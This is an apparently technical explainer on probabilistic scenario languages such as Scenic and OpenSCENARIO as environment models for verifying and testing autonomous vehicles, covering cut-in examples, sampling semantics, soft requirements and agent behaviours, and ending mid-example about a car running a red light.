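# Probabilistic scenario languages as environment models for autonomous systems

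## Why autonomy needs an explicit model of its environment

A scenario description language is a formal notation for an autonomous system's surroundings, including the road or airspace, other vehicles and people, the weather, and the condition of the sensors. An engineer writes a program in the language, and software turns it into situations that a simulator can run or a test crew can stage on a track. Two prominent examples are Scenic, a research language from the University of California, and OpenSCENARIO, a standard from the automotive industry association ASAM. Developers use such languages mostly for self-driving cars, but also for aircraft and robots.

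The system under test is the vehicle, robot or component being evaluated, and the vehicle that carries it is usually called the ego in scenario programs. An environment model explicitly describes everything outside the system under test that can affect its behaviour. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) calls such models "an essential prerequisite to any formal analysis". The reason starts with how a vehicle and its surroundings act on each other.

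### The closed loop

An autonomous vehicle measures its surroundings, picks an action and carries it out. The action changes the surroundings, so the next measurement depends on what the vehicle just did. Engineers call this a closed loop.

In a cut-in, a common event on motorways, a car from the neighbouring lane moves directly ahead of the system under test. Suppose the gap at that moment is between 5 and 40 m and the other car is 0 to 10 m/s slower. Time to collision, the time left before impact if both vehicles hold their speed, is the gap divided by the speed difference. It is 4 seconds for a gap of 20 m and a difference of 5 m/s, but only half a second for a gap of 5 m and a difference of 10 m/s.

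In practice the vehicles rarely hold their speed. The system under test brakes, the gap stops shrinking, and a tenth of a second later the radar measures a different distance. The driver behind brakes too, or swerves. The driver who cut in may look in the mirror and accelerate. Three seconds later, the situation depends on how hard the system braked in the first half second. Recorded sensor data cannot reproduce this, because the other cars in a recording respond to the vehicle that made it, not to the system under test. Even a requested cut-in may not happen as specified, and ASAM's *Key terminology* allows the scenario a user observes to differ from the one the user asked for.

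In this literature, a scene is the configuration of objects, agents and conditions at one moment, such as the instant when the other car's wheel crosses the lane marking, 20 m ahead, in light rain. A scenario is a scene together with how it develops over time, here the lane change and the braking that follows. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) quotes fuller versions of both definitions, which an ISO safety standard adopted in slightly different wording. A simulator is a program that computes each scene from the previous one and the actions of all the agents. Each run produces a trace, the recorded sequence of states, such as the positions and speeds of both cars every tenth of a second.

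The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which developers designed an automated system, such as motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 130 km/h. It sets limits on the environment but does not specify what happens within them. This example ODD includes both a car that cuts in with half a second to spare and one that cuts in with a minute to spare.

### Proofs relative to an environment

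Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system meets its requirements. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier as a tool that takes three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ. It outputs yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a trace in which the system violates the property. *Trustworthy AI* (Jeannette Wing, 2020) writes the claim as $E, M \models P$, meaning that the model M satisfies the property P in the environment E.

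The property is the specification, a precise statement of what must hold in every run. For the cut-in it could be that the distance to the car ahead never reaches zero. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example from aviation:

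$$\Box\,\neg(d_h < 500 \land d_v < 100)$$

One safety property for aircraft requires that two aircraft never be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. The system under test controls only one of the two aircraft. Corso and colleagues observe that safety properties generally depend on both the system and its environment, so a test has to cover them together.

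The same system can satisfy or violate the same specification depending on E. Suppose the system under test has settled 10 m behind the car that cut in, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and the system starts braking half a second after the other car. If E contains only cars that hold their speed after a cut-in, the distance never reaches zero and the specification holds. If E also contains cars that brake to a standstill, and both vehicles brake equally hard, the system travels an extra 30 × 0.5 = 15 m before its brakes act. That is more than the 10 m gap, so the cars collide and the system violates the specification.

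Engineers can write this dependence down as a contract, which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component gives when the assumption holds. Here the assumption would be that the car ahead keeps its speed, and the guarantee would be that no collision follows. Engineers can also use contracts to specify tests and work out which tests they can combine, as Graebener does in a Caltech thesis.

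Regulators already state assumptions about the environment explicitly. UN Regulation 157 governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems. In the text that Lexploria reproduces, its rule on cut-ins applies only if the car cutting in maintains its lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For situations outside its specific clauses, the regulation requires the level of risk reduction that a competent and careful human driver could achieve. A European Commission publication, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, describes two models that separate preventable from unpreventable situations in three types of motorway event.

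A written assumption also gives the vehicle something to check on the road. Seshia and colleagues propose that designers look for assumptions that are sufficient for the specification and that the system can monitor while it runs, so that it can react when one fails. They report success only in simple cases. In much of robotics, the assumptions have stayed unwritten. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) found that verifying a robot's high-level control can often leave in place an implicit assumption that the environment is static and known.

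### What mileage and test lists leave unstated

Driving on real roads might seem to avoid the problem, since the real environment needs no model. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how much driving it would take. Let R be the probability of completing a mile without a failure. After n miles without one, the confidence C that reliability is at least R follows from

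$$C = 1 - R^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If their true rate were the same as the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far.

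Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, reached far smaller numbers than RAND by using crash data and a different target, which he names after the "Vision Zero" goal for fatal crashes. He found that a few million miles would usually suffice for fleets in California, the United States and China, but that Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its conventional cars already have so few fatal crashes. The required mileage therefore depends on where the comparison drivers drive.

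Both calculations assume that each mile is a draw from one fixed population of miles, and no amount of mileage can establish that. When a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers took the RAND graph to mean that a million miles was enough to match the human crash rate, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the miles had to come "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of human drivers. An exposure distribution is how often situations occur in actual use, and a test distribution is how often they occur in the tests. A mileage total is evidence about actual use only to the extent that the two match. A million miles on wide, dry roads might include a handful of cut-ins below 10 m, or none, and the total doesn't show which. The fleet's routes, seasons and hours of operation are therefore an environment model, but nobody has stated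 it in a form that anyone else can inspect.

A fixed list of test cases has a similar shortcoming. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), following the ISO safety documents, defines a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria. For the cut-in, an engineer might test gaps from 5 to 40 m in 5 m steps at every whole speed difference from 0 to 10 m/s, which makes 88 tests. Even if a system passes them all, any conclusion about a gap of 7 m assumes that its behaviour changes smoothly between the tested points. This assumption is risky for software with learned components because, as Seshia and colleagues note, small changes to an input can make a learned classifier fail. The list also omits how often each of the 88 situations arises in traffic.

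### Levels of scenario

An explicit model can specify the environment at several levels of detail. The usual names for these levels come from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel et al., 2018). A functional scenario is described in ordinary language, such as "a slower car cuts in on the motorway". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 40 m and a speed difference of 0 to 10 m/s, optionally with probability distributions over the ranges. A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, such as 20 m and 5 m/s. To turn a concrete scenario into a test case, the engineer must still add the behaviour expected of the system.

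Abstract scenarios entered the terminology later. An abstract scenario is a formal description that uses relations and constraints. For example, a car is first in the neighbouring lane and later in the ego's lane, ahead of it and moving more slowly. Any course of events that satisfies these relations belongs to the scenario, including one where the car hesitates halfway across the lane marking, which the two parameters above cannot express.

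Neurohr and colleagues treat a logical scenario as a function from a parameter space, here the rectangle [5, 40] × [0, 10], to concrete scenarios. They treat an abstract scenario as a formula in temporal logic together with a model of how the agents can behave. If an agent faces a yes-or-no choice at each of n steps, there are $2^n$ possible histories. One formula of constant size can describe them all, whereas a logical scenario must include every choice explicitly. However, it is harder to generate a runnable example from a formula. Drawing thousands of cases from parameter ranges takes seconds, while finding a history that satisfies a formula means solving a system of constraints, and for some logics no algorithm can do this in general. Neurohr and colleagues think the two forms are about equally expressive for practical purposes.

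Researchers use the word "scenario" in different ways. Neurohr and colleagues point out that "concrete scenario" can mean the fixed starting conditions before a run or the complete history after it. In a closed loop, the starting conditions alone don't determine the history, which also depends on what the system under test does. Fremont and colleagues use "scenario" for the whole distribution that a Scenic program defines.

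### Script, set and distribution

The conclusions that can be drawn from an environment model depend mostly on which of three forms it takes. The simplest is a script, a single course of events with every value fixed. An engineer who has found a crash in a cut-in with a gap of 12 m can replay it after each software change to see whether the crash is gone, but the result applies only to that cut-in.

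A set of allowed possibilities supports a much stronger claim. If x is everything the environment contributes to a run, f(x) is the resulting trace and ψ is the specification, a worst-case proof establishes that f(x) satisfies ψ for every x in the set. The set can safely be larger than the real one it contains, because a system that never fails in the larger set never fails in the smaller one. Seshia and colleagues explain that verification of device drivers and computer memory protocols has long relied on such over-approximate models, but that in city traffic they are likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless.

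The cut-in example already shows this problem. To avoid a car that is g m ahead, v m/s slower and holding its speed, the system must brake at no less than $v^2/(2g)$. In the worst case in the set, at 10 m/s and 5 m, that is 10 m/s², about the limit of good tyres on dry asphalt. A delay of 0.2 seconds uses up 2 m of the gap and raises the required braking to nearly 17 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach. The verifier therefore returns a counterexample for every ordinary car. The engineer can shrink the set, which means making a new claim about how people drive, or restrict the requirement to preventable cases, as Regulation 157 does.

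When engineers cannot prove that a system meets its specification, they often search the set for failures instead. Falsification is the search for an x whose trace violates the specification, such as a gap and a speed difference at which the system hits the other car. Finding one shows that the system can fail in the model. A search that finds no such x does not prove that none exists, though confidence grows as the search continues. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that successful searches tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

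A probability distribution over the possibilities adds how often each occurs. Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

the expected share of runs that violate the specification when x follows the distribution. With the same information engineers can also look for the most likely failure, which is often the one to repair first.

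The number is only as accurate as the distribution behind it. Suppose a system collides in a cut-in exactly when the time to collision is under 2 seconds, that is, when the gap in metres is less than twice the speed difference in metres per second. If gaps and speed differences are independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges, this happens in 16% of cut-ins. If the ranges stay the same but the probability density of the gap rises linearly from zero at 5 m, to reflect the view that few drivers squeeze into so small a space, the figure drops below 5%. A worst-case proof would give the same result for both models, because they allow the same cut-ins. When the probabilities are themselves uncertain, a model can represent that uncertainty. Seshia and colleagues suggest using convex Markov decision processes, in which the probability of moving from one state to the next need not be a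 single exact number.

The value of such a model depends on its fidelity and coverage. Fidelity is how closely the modelled behaviour matches the real thing for the purpose at hand. A test of a braking controller may need only correct positions and speeds, while a test of the camera software needs convincing images of wet tarmac. Coverage is the share of a defined space of situations that the tests have exercised. According to Corso and colleagues, engineers deem a system safe either when adequate exploration of the possible disturbances has found no failure, or when the estimated probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. Adequate exploration requires coverage, which can include only disturbances that somebody put into the model. Any error in the assumed frequencies carries over to the estimated probability, and for the cut-in, a different guess about one parameter changed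 that estimate by more than a factor of three.

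## How a Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes

In Scenic, an engineer writes a guess about how drivers choose their gaps as a line of code that anyone can read and change. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, first described the language in a technical report in April 2018, and Fremont and colleagues published it at a programming-languages conference in 2019. That version described single scenes, and in 2020 Fremont and colleagues added agents that act over time. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) added three-dimensional geometry in Scenic 3, which they presented in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*.

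Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, which means its programs can make random choices. Each run may produce a different scene, and the program represents the distribution of those scenes. Researchers mostly use probabilistic programming for inference, which means working out the likely causes of observed data. Scenic programs instead generate scenes for testing and training. In 2019, Fremont and colleagues knew of no earlier use of probabilistic programming to generate tests.

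Random choices alone don't give useful scenes. If a program scatters a dozen cars uniformly over a map, many face sideways or backwards and some overlap. A grammar, a set of rules for assembling a scene piece by piece, gives the engineer more control but cannot easily enforce a condition on the whole scene. Constraints can do that, but it is hard to describe a whole scene with them alone. A Scenic program therefore builds the scene step by step and then applies constraints to the result.

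### The opening scene of a cut-in

The following Scenic 3 program describes the cut-in at the moment the other car reaches the lane marking. Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second.

```
param map = localPath('motorway.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

gap = Range(5, 40)
slower = Range(0, 10)

ego = new Car with speed 30
spot = new OrientedPoint at (front of ego) offset by (2.7, gap),
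    facing roadDirection
other = new Car ahead of spot,
    facing Range(0, 5) deg relative to roadDirection,
    with speed 30 - slower
```

The first line names a file that contains the road map. The second loads a world model, a library that defines the types of objects and where they can be. Scenic itself contains only general geometry, so the class `Car` and the field `roadDirection`, which gives the direction of traffic at each point of the road, come from the library. This library works with more than one simulator, and Fremont and colleagues used the same code to generate scenes in both CARLA and LGSVL.

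`Range(5, 40)` draws a number uniformly between 5 and 40. An engineer can use a different distribution, such as one that makes small gaps rarer. The language includes normal, truncated normal and weighted discrete distributions, and engineers can add others. Scenic draws the number once, and every later use of the name `gap` refers to that number. Similarly, if x is a draw from 0 to 1, the pair (x, x) always lies on the diagonal of the unit square. The `resample` function makes an independent draw from the same distribution.

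The line that creates the ego gives only its speed, so its other properties take default values from the class `Car`. In the Berkeley group's world model for the video game Grand Theft Auto V, the default position is a uniformly random point on the road, and the default heading is the direction of traffic there. The class also picks the type of car uniformly from 13 in the game, and its colour according to real-world statistics. These defaults are assumptions about traffic that do not appear in the ten lines above.

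An `OrientedPoint` is a location with a direction but no size. The one called `spot` is `gap` metres ahead of the ego's front bumper and 2.7 m to the right. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the other car is 1.9 m wide and the ego is in the middle of its lane, that offset puts the other car's left side on the lane marking, since 3.5/2 + 1.9/2 = 2.7. By default, though, the ego can be anywhere on the road surface, so a more careful program would place it on a lane's centre line.

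The phrases after `new Car` are specifiers. Each one sets one or more properties of the object and may depend on others. `ahead of spot` places the car's rear bumper at the spot, so it needs the car's length, which in the Grand Theft Auto library depends on the type of car. The `facing` specifier turns the car up to 5 degrees to the left of the traffic direction, which changes as the road bends, so it needs the car's position. Scenic therefore determines the type first, then the length, the position and the heading, whatever order the engineer wrote the specifiers in. In an ordinary object-oriented language, the engineer would have to choose the type of car, look up its length, calculate the position and pass the results to the function that creates the car.

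Two specifiers can set the same property. `ahead of spot` also supplies the spot's heading as an optional value, so `facing` overrides it. An optional value overrides the class default. If two specifiers set the same property and neither value is optional, Scenic reports an error. Otherwise, it builds a graph of the dependencies between specifiers and evaluates them in an order that respects every dependency. No such order exists if the graph contains a loop. Fremont and colleagues give the example of a car that has to be to the left of a fixed point and face along the road. Scenic can't place the car beside the point without knowing its heading, which depends on the car's position, so it rejects the program.

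An engineer can also start from a single fixed scene, such as the crash at a gap of 12 m. The line `mutate other` adds normally distributed noise to the other car's position and heading, by default with standard deviations of 1 m and 5 degrees. The program then defines a distribution over scenes close to the crash, and the engineer can check whether the system also fails in those.

### From random runs to a distribution

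Each run of the program produces a scene, which assigns a value to every property of every object and to any global settings, such as the weather. If the program has moving agents, the run also produces a rule for choosing their actions. The probability density of a run is the product of the densities of its random choices. In the cut-in, every combination of gap and speed difference has density 1/35 × 1/10 = 1/350.

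A hard requirement, which the engineer writes as `require` followed by a condition, must hold in every scene. The semantics of Scenic, the mathematical definition of what a program means, discards all runs that violate a requirement and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1 again. If $p(s)$ is the density of a scene $s$ before the requirement $R$, the density afterwards is

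$$p(s \mid R) = \begin{cases} p(s)/\Pr(R) & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } R,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Requirements in a Scenic program condition its distribution over scenes, as in ordinary conditional probability. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, x becomes uniform between 0.5 and 1.

A requirement that connects two variables can change the shape of their distributions as well as their ranges. Let x and y be independent and uniform between 0 and 10, and require y > x. For a given x, a share (10 − x)/10 of the possible values of y satisfies the condition, so runs with a small x survive more often. Half of all runs survive, and among these x has the density (10 − x)/50. Its mean is

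$$\int_0^{10} x\,\frac{10-x}{50}\,dx = \frac{10}{3} \approx 3.33.$$

The program still contains the line `x = Range(0, 10)`, but the mean of x has fallen from 5 to 3.33.

The same thing happens in the cut-in if the engineer excludes cases with a time to collision under 2 seconds by writing `require gap > 2 * slower`. This discards 16% of the runs, raises the mean gap from 22.5 to 24.9 m and lowers the mean speed difference from 5 to 4.5 m/s. The gap and speed difference are also no longer independent, because the largest speed differences now occur only with gaps of nearly 20 m or more. An engineer who has fitted a distribution to traffic data should therefore compare the data with the scenes the program generates, since the scenes may no longer follow the declared distribution.

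Scenic imposes some requirements by default. In the 2019 and 2020 versions, every object must lie inside the workspace, must not overlap another object and must be visible from the ego. The default view distance is 50 m. If the engineer extended the range of gaps to 80 m and left these defaults unchanged, gaps of 60 or 70 m would never appear, even though the range includes them.

The effect of the default requirements can also depend on the shape of the road. On a bend with a radius of 200 m, a point 40 m straight ahead of a car is about 4 m too far towards the outside of the bend. If the ego is in the left lane of a two-lane carriageway that bends to the left, the other car ends up off the road at this distance and Scenic discards the scene, so long gaps become rarer than short ones on such bends. If the road bends to the right, the other car lands mostly in the ego's own lane, and Scenic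 accepts the scene even though it isn't a cut-in. The `following` specifier avoids both problems by measuring the distance along the road, which the 2019 implementation approximated with four straight steps.

Scenic can check requirements only against the map in the world model. Grand Theft Auto V has no map that other software can read, so Fremont and colleagues reconstructed its roads from a schematic overhead picture of the game world. The reconstruction was imperfect, so some scenes that met every requirement had cars on pavements or central reservations. The group removed those images by hand, which had the same effect as adding a hard requirement, although no program includes it.

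### Soft requirements

A soft requirement has to hold only with a stated probability. Fremont and colleagues suggest using one to ensure that at least 90% of training images contain a car driving on the right-hand side of the road. The engineer writes `require[0.9]` followed by the condition. Scenic then enforces the condition with probability 0.9 and otherwise ignores it, as if tossing a biased coin. The 2019 and 2020 papers both claim that the condition then holds with at least the stated probability, but whether it does depends on when Scenic tosses the coin.

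Take a stated probability p = 0.5 and a condition that holds in a share q = 0.1 of all scenes. If Scenic tosses the coin once for each scene it delivers, and sticks to the result until it has found an acceptable scene, it enforces the condition in half of the delivered scenes. In the other half the condition holds by chance a tenth of the time, so the total share is

$$p + (1-p)\,q = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55.$$

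The result is very different if Scenic tosses the coin again on every attempt. In 100 attempts, it enforces the condition 50 times and accepts only 5 of those scenes. It accepts all of the other 50, and the condition happens to hold in 5 of them. That makes 10 scenes out of 55:

$$\frac{q}{pq + 1 - p} = \frac{0.1}{0.55} \approx 0.18.$$

According to Scenic's *Scene Generation* documentation, the tool first decides which requirements to enforce for the current sample. When it rejects an attempt, it draws new values but keeps that decision. The condition therefore holds in 55% of scenes. Since $p + (1-p)q$ is never less than $p$, the papers' claim holds for the software.

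However, the formal semantics in the appendix of the 2019 paper gives the other answer, 18%. It treats the coin toss as a random choice within the run, like any other, discards the runs that violate a requirement, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Fremont and colleagues write in the same appendix that the condition clearly holds with probability at least p, but under this definition that is true only if q is at least p/(1 + p), which is one third for p = 0.5. In the example with 90% of images, the condition would already have to hold in 47% of scenes without the requirement. Anyone who uses the published semantics to prove something about a program with soft requirements would therefore be proving it about a different distribution from the one that the tool samples.

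### Rejection sampling and pruning

The tool generates scenes by rejection sampling. It draws a value for every random choice, checks the requirements and starts again if any of them fails. This works for arbitrarily complicated requirements, and the accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution that the requirements define, but it can take many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability a (the acceptance rate), a scene takes 1/a attempts on average. The requirement y > x takes two attempts on average, and accepting only cut-ins with a time to collision under 2 seconds takes about six. If a scene has to meet ten independent conditions that each hold half the time, the average rises to 1,024.

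If the requirements have probability zero, rejection sampling never produces a scene. By default, Scenic's scene-generation function stops after 2,000 attempts. For example, `require gap == 20` has this problem when `gap` is drawn from a continuous range, because the value is practically never exactly 20. The engineer can write `gap = 20` instead.

This limit can make a soft requirement hold less often than its stated probability. For example, if a condition holds in only one scene in a thousand and is required with probability 0.5, Scenic fails to find a scene within 2,000 attempts about 14% of the time when it enforces the condition. If a script responds to each failure by calling the function again, Scenic chooses again at random whether to enforce the condition. The condition then holds in about 46% of the scenes that the script collects.

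Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, and a scene took a few seconds to generate. Their programs ranged from a single car to three lanes of bumper-to-bumper traffic. The tool has four methods for reducing the number of attempts by excluding some positions before it starts sampling, which the group calls pruning.

Pruning by containment uses the fact that an object has to fit inside a region such as the road. Its centre can't be closer to the edge of the region than the shortest distance r from the centre to the object's own outline. If the program draws the centre uniformly from a region R and the object has to lie inside a region C, Scenic can draw it from

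$$R \cap \mathrm{erode}(C, r),$$

where erode(C, r) is C without a strip of width r along its edge. For a car 1.9 m wide on a road 7 m wide, r is 0.95 m, and this removes 27% of the road surface.

Pruning by orientation applies when two objects follow the direction of traffic, the angle between them is restricted and they are at most a distance M apart. One of the group's programs places a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the ego and up to 10 m to either side, and requires it to face roughly towards the ego. M is then $\sqrt{40^2 + 10^2} \approx 41$ m. Scenic divides the map into polygons in which the direction of traffic is constant. For each polygon P, it finds all the polygons $Q_i$ with a suitable direction and keeps only

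$$P \cap \mathrm{dilate}\Big(\bigcup_i Q_i,\, M\Big),$$

the part of P that is within M of one of them. A one-way street more than 41 m from any road with oncoming traffic drops out completely.

Pruning by size uses the minimum width of a group of objects. For example, the program for bumper-to-bumper traffic puts three columns of cars side by side, and Scenic can compute the group's minimum width from the offsets between the columns. If a polygon is narrower than that, at least one car must be in another polygon, so Scenic keeps only the parts of the narrow polygon that are within M of another one.

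Pruning by reachability needs a notion of time, so Scenic added it only in the 2020 version. If a car has to enter an intersection within time T and its speed can't exceed S, it has to start within distance ST of the intersection. For 10 seconds and 15 m/s, that is 150 m. If the car also has to stay on the road, Scenic can tighten the limit by counting only paths along the road.

All four methods remove only positions that could never be part of an acceptable scene, so they make sampling faster without changing the distribution. Fremont and colleagues report that pruning could reduce the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. Pruning requires geometry simple enough to analyse in advance, so a Scenic program can't branch on a random value except inside an agent's behaviour. An engineer who wants a lorry in a third of the scenes and a car in the rest has to draw the type of vehicle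 from a weighted list instead of writing an `if` statement. The group also considered Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move through the possible scenes in small random steps, but left it for future work.

Scenic also lets another program choose some of the values, called external parameters. A search tool can use the results of earlier simulations to choose values that are more likely to make the system fail. This is useful for falsification, but the share of failures among these scenes is not an estimate of how often the system fails, because the distribution of the values depends on the search strategy as well as the Scenic program.

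### Shapes and visibility in Scenic 3

Before version 3, Scenic modelled a flat world. Each object had a position on a map, a single angle for its direction and a rectangle for its outline. This kept the syntax simple and was reasonable for cars on level roads. But a car on a flyover occupied the same place on the map as a car on the road beneath it, so the rule against overlapping objects discarded every scene that contained both. The map also had no altitude, which made it a poor model for drones.

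Scenic's release notes list three-dimensional geometry and precise shapes among the additions in version 3. Its source code represents the space an object occupies as a mesh, a surface usually made of small triangles, and tests whether the meshes of two objects intersect. This matters for objects with openings, such as bridges. A box around a bridge includes the space under the arch, so a test that used boxes would reject a scene with a lorry passing through, but the mesh test allows it. A more exact shape can therefore change the distribution by changing which scenes Scenic discards.

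Version 3 also made visibility more realistic. In the 2020 version, an object's view covered everything within a set distance and angle, by default 50 m in all directions, and nothing blocked it, so a pedestrian directly behind a parked van counted as visible. The visibility check in Scenic's source code treats every other object as a possible obstacle, unless that object is set not to block the view. A program can also require that one object not be visible from another. An engineer can use this for a child who starts out hidden behind the van and later runs into the road.

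Checking meshes takes more computation than checking rectangles, so the code includes optional tests that can reject a scene early. One of them checks all the objects for collisions at once. Skipping an optional test doesn't change the distribution, because the compulsory tests reject any scene it would have rejected.

Programs from the 2019 and 2020 papers may need changes before they run in Scenic 3. For example, the older programs create a car with `Car`, while the newer syntax uses `new Car`. Anyone who keeps a Scenic program as evidence for a safety claim therefore also needs to keep the version number, the world model and the map. These determine the default values and requirements, and the same program can define a different distribution if those defaults change.

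## How other agents act and react during a run

The cut-in program describes only the moment when the other car reaches the lane marking. To model what happens next, an engineer gives the other car a behaviour, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions at each time step. Each run of a Scenic program with behaviours produces a scene, which is the starting state, and a policy, which maps the history of scenes to the agents' next actions. If $s_t$ is the scene at time step t, the agents' actions are

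$$a_t = \pi(s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_t).$$

The policy can make random choices of its own, such as how hard a driver brakes.

The policy contains no physics. An action is something an agent can do instantly, such as setting the steering angle or switching on the headlights, and the simulator works out where the car ends up. If $u_t$ is the action of the system under test, the next scene is

$$s_{t+1} = \mathrm{sim}(s_t, a_t, u_t).$$

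Fremont and colleagues chose this division because cars, aircraft and underwater vehicles respond so differently to their controls. Scenic treats the simulator as a black box, so it has to run the simulation to find out whether a lane change will end in a collision. Fremont and colleagues note that this makes the standard inference methods of probabilistic programming harder to use.

The division also lets engineers connect the language to many simulators. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark that uses Scenic programs, lists CARLA and MetaDrive among them, and *VAST* (2026) combines Scenic with the AWSIM simulator and the Autoware driving software. The same policy can produce different traces in two simulators, for example if a car brakes harder in one. An environment model with moving agents therefore consists of both the program and a particular simulator.

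### Behaviours and interrupts

The behaviour below is for a car that starts in the lane to the right of the ego, with a lorry some way ahead in the ego's lane.

```
behavior CutIn(trigger, lorry):
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=25)
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < trigger:
        newLane = self.laneSection.fasterLane
        do LaneChangeBehavior(laneSectionToSwitch=newLane,
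                              target_speed=25)
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=25,
                              laneToFollow=newLane.lane)
    interrupt when (distance from self to lorry) < 20:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)
```

The engineer attaches the `CutIn` behaviour to the car by writing `with behavior CutIn(25, lorry)`. A `take` statement issues actions and pauses the behaviour until the next time step. A `do` statement hands control to another behaviour, here `FollowLaneBehavior` from the driving library, which loops endlessly and calculates the throttle and steering at each step.

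The car follows its lane until an `interrupt when` condition becomes true. Scenic checks these conditions at every time step, and later clauses take priority over earlier ones. If the lorry comes within 20 m halfway through the lane change, the car brakes fully at every step while the lorry is that close, then resumes the lane change where it stopped. The last `do` statement in the lane-change clause never finishes. Without it, the clause would end once the car was in the new lane and start again at the next step, because the ego would still be within 25 m.

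An engineer can override a finished behaviour without editing it by wrapping it in another `try` statement, because the outer statement's interrupts take priority. Scenic's tutorial *Dynamic Scenarios* uses this to make a car that otherwise drives normally brake for five seconds when it enters a certain area.

In the static program, the gap was a random value with a declared distribution. Here the engineer chooses only the distance that triggers the lane change, and the gap then depends on what both cars do. Suppose the ego travels at 30 m/s, both cars are 4.5 m long, and the other car needs 1.5 seconds to cross into the ego's lane. Scenic measures the 25 m trigger distance between the cars' centres, so the bumpers are about 20 m apart when the lane change starts. If the ego holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 7.5 m to about 13 m. If the ego brakes at 5 m/s² until it matches the other car's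 speed, the gap shrinks by only 2.5 m, to about 18 m.

Small details of a condition can make a driver behave strangely. In one example from the tutorial, a car brakes fully whenever any object comes within 5 m, including objects behind it. If the system under test followed the car within that distance, the car would brake.

The point at which a behaviour makes its random choices also affects what it models. In another of the tutorial's examples, a car's behaviour draws the distance at which the car brakes for pedestrians once, at the start, but draws a new braking strength at every step, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 50 steps the variations largely cancel out, and the average strength has a standard deviation of only 0.02/√50 ≈ 0.003. This models a driver whose braking varies slightly from moment to moment. To model a population with both gentle and hard brakers,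 the engineer has to draw the strength once per driver.

Engineers can combine whole scenarios in a similar way. Fremont and colleagues describe a program that picks one of three events during a run: a car running a red light (weight 2), a jaywalker (weight 1) or a parked car (weight 1). Scenic chooses only among events whose preconditions hold at that moment. The red-light runner therefore has a probability of 2/4 where all three events are possible, but 2/3 on a road without a hard shoulder, where there is no room for the parked car. How often each event occurs depends on the ego vehicle's route.

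### One time step

Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios* sets out the order of operations within a time step. Leaving aside some details for programs that combine several scenarios, it is as follows:

1. Scenic checks the requirements that apply to the whole run. If the run has already violated one, Scenic discards it.
2. It saves the values that the program asks it to record.
3. It runs the monitors, which are functions that watch the run without controlling any agent.
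4. If the run has reached its time limit or another stopping condition, Scenic checks the remaining requirements and ends the simulation.
5. Otherwise it runs each agent's behaviour until the behaviour chooses an action or decides to wait.
6. It passes the actions to the simulator, which advances by one time step.
7. It reads back the new positions, speeds and other changing properties of every object.

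All behaviours use the state that Scenic read back at the end of the previous step. If the ego brakes, the other driver can respond one step later at the earliest. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car at 30 m/s covers 3 m per step. Behaviours can also communicate through shared variables, and then the order in which Scenic runs them can affect the result. By default, Scenic runs them in the order that the program defines their agents.

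An engineer can set requirements on a whole run with the temporal operators also used in specifications. `require always` discards a run if its condition is ever false, and `require eventually` discards it if the condition never becomes true. The engineer can use `until` to require that one car stay out of an intersection until another has entered it, and can write a monitor for more complicated rules. One monitor in the tutorial counts how many time steps a car spends in an intersection and discards the run if the count exceeds 100.

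A behaviour can also have preconditions, which must hold when it starts, and invariants, which must hold whenever it resumes. For example, a lane-following behaviour might have the invariant that the car is on the road. If the car has swerved onto the verge to avoid an accident, the invariant fails and Scenic discards the run, unless the engineer has written an `except` clause that gives the car something else to do, such as steering back onto the road.

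### A car that runs a red light

Fremont and colleagues used a dynamic program to test a driving agent in CARLA. The agent could follow lanes, obey traffic lights and avoid collisions. It had a planner and a controller but no perception software, so none of its failures came from misreading camera images.

In the scenario, the agent approaches an intersection to turn right. Its light turns green, but a car on the crossing road runs the red light, and the agent has to decide whether to yield or turn. The crossing car's behaviour still makes it slow down to keep a minimum distance from any car in front.

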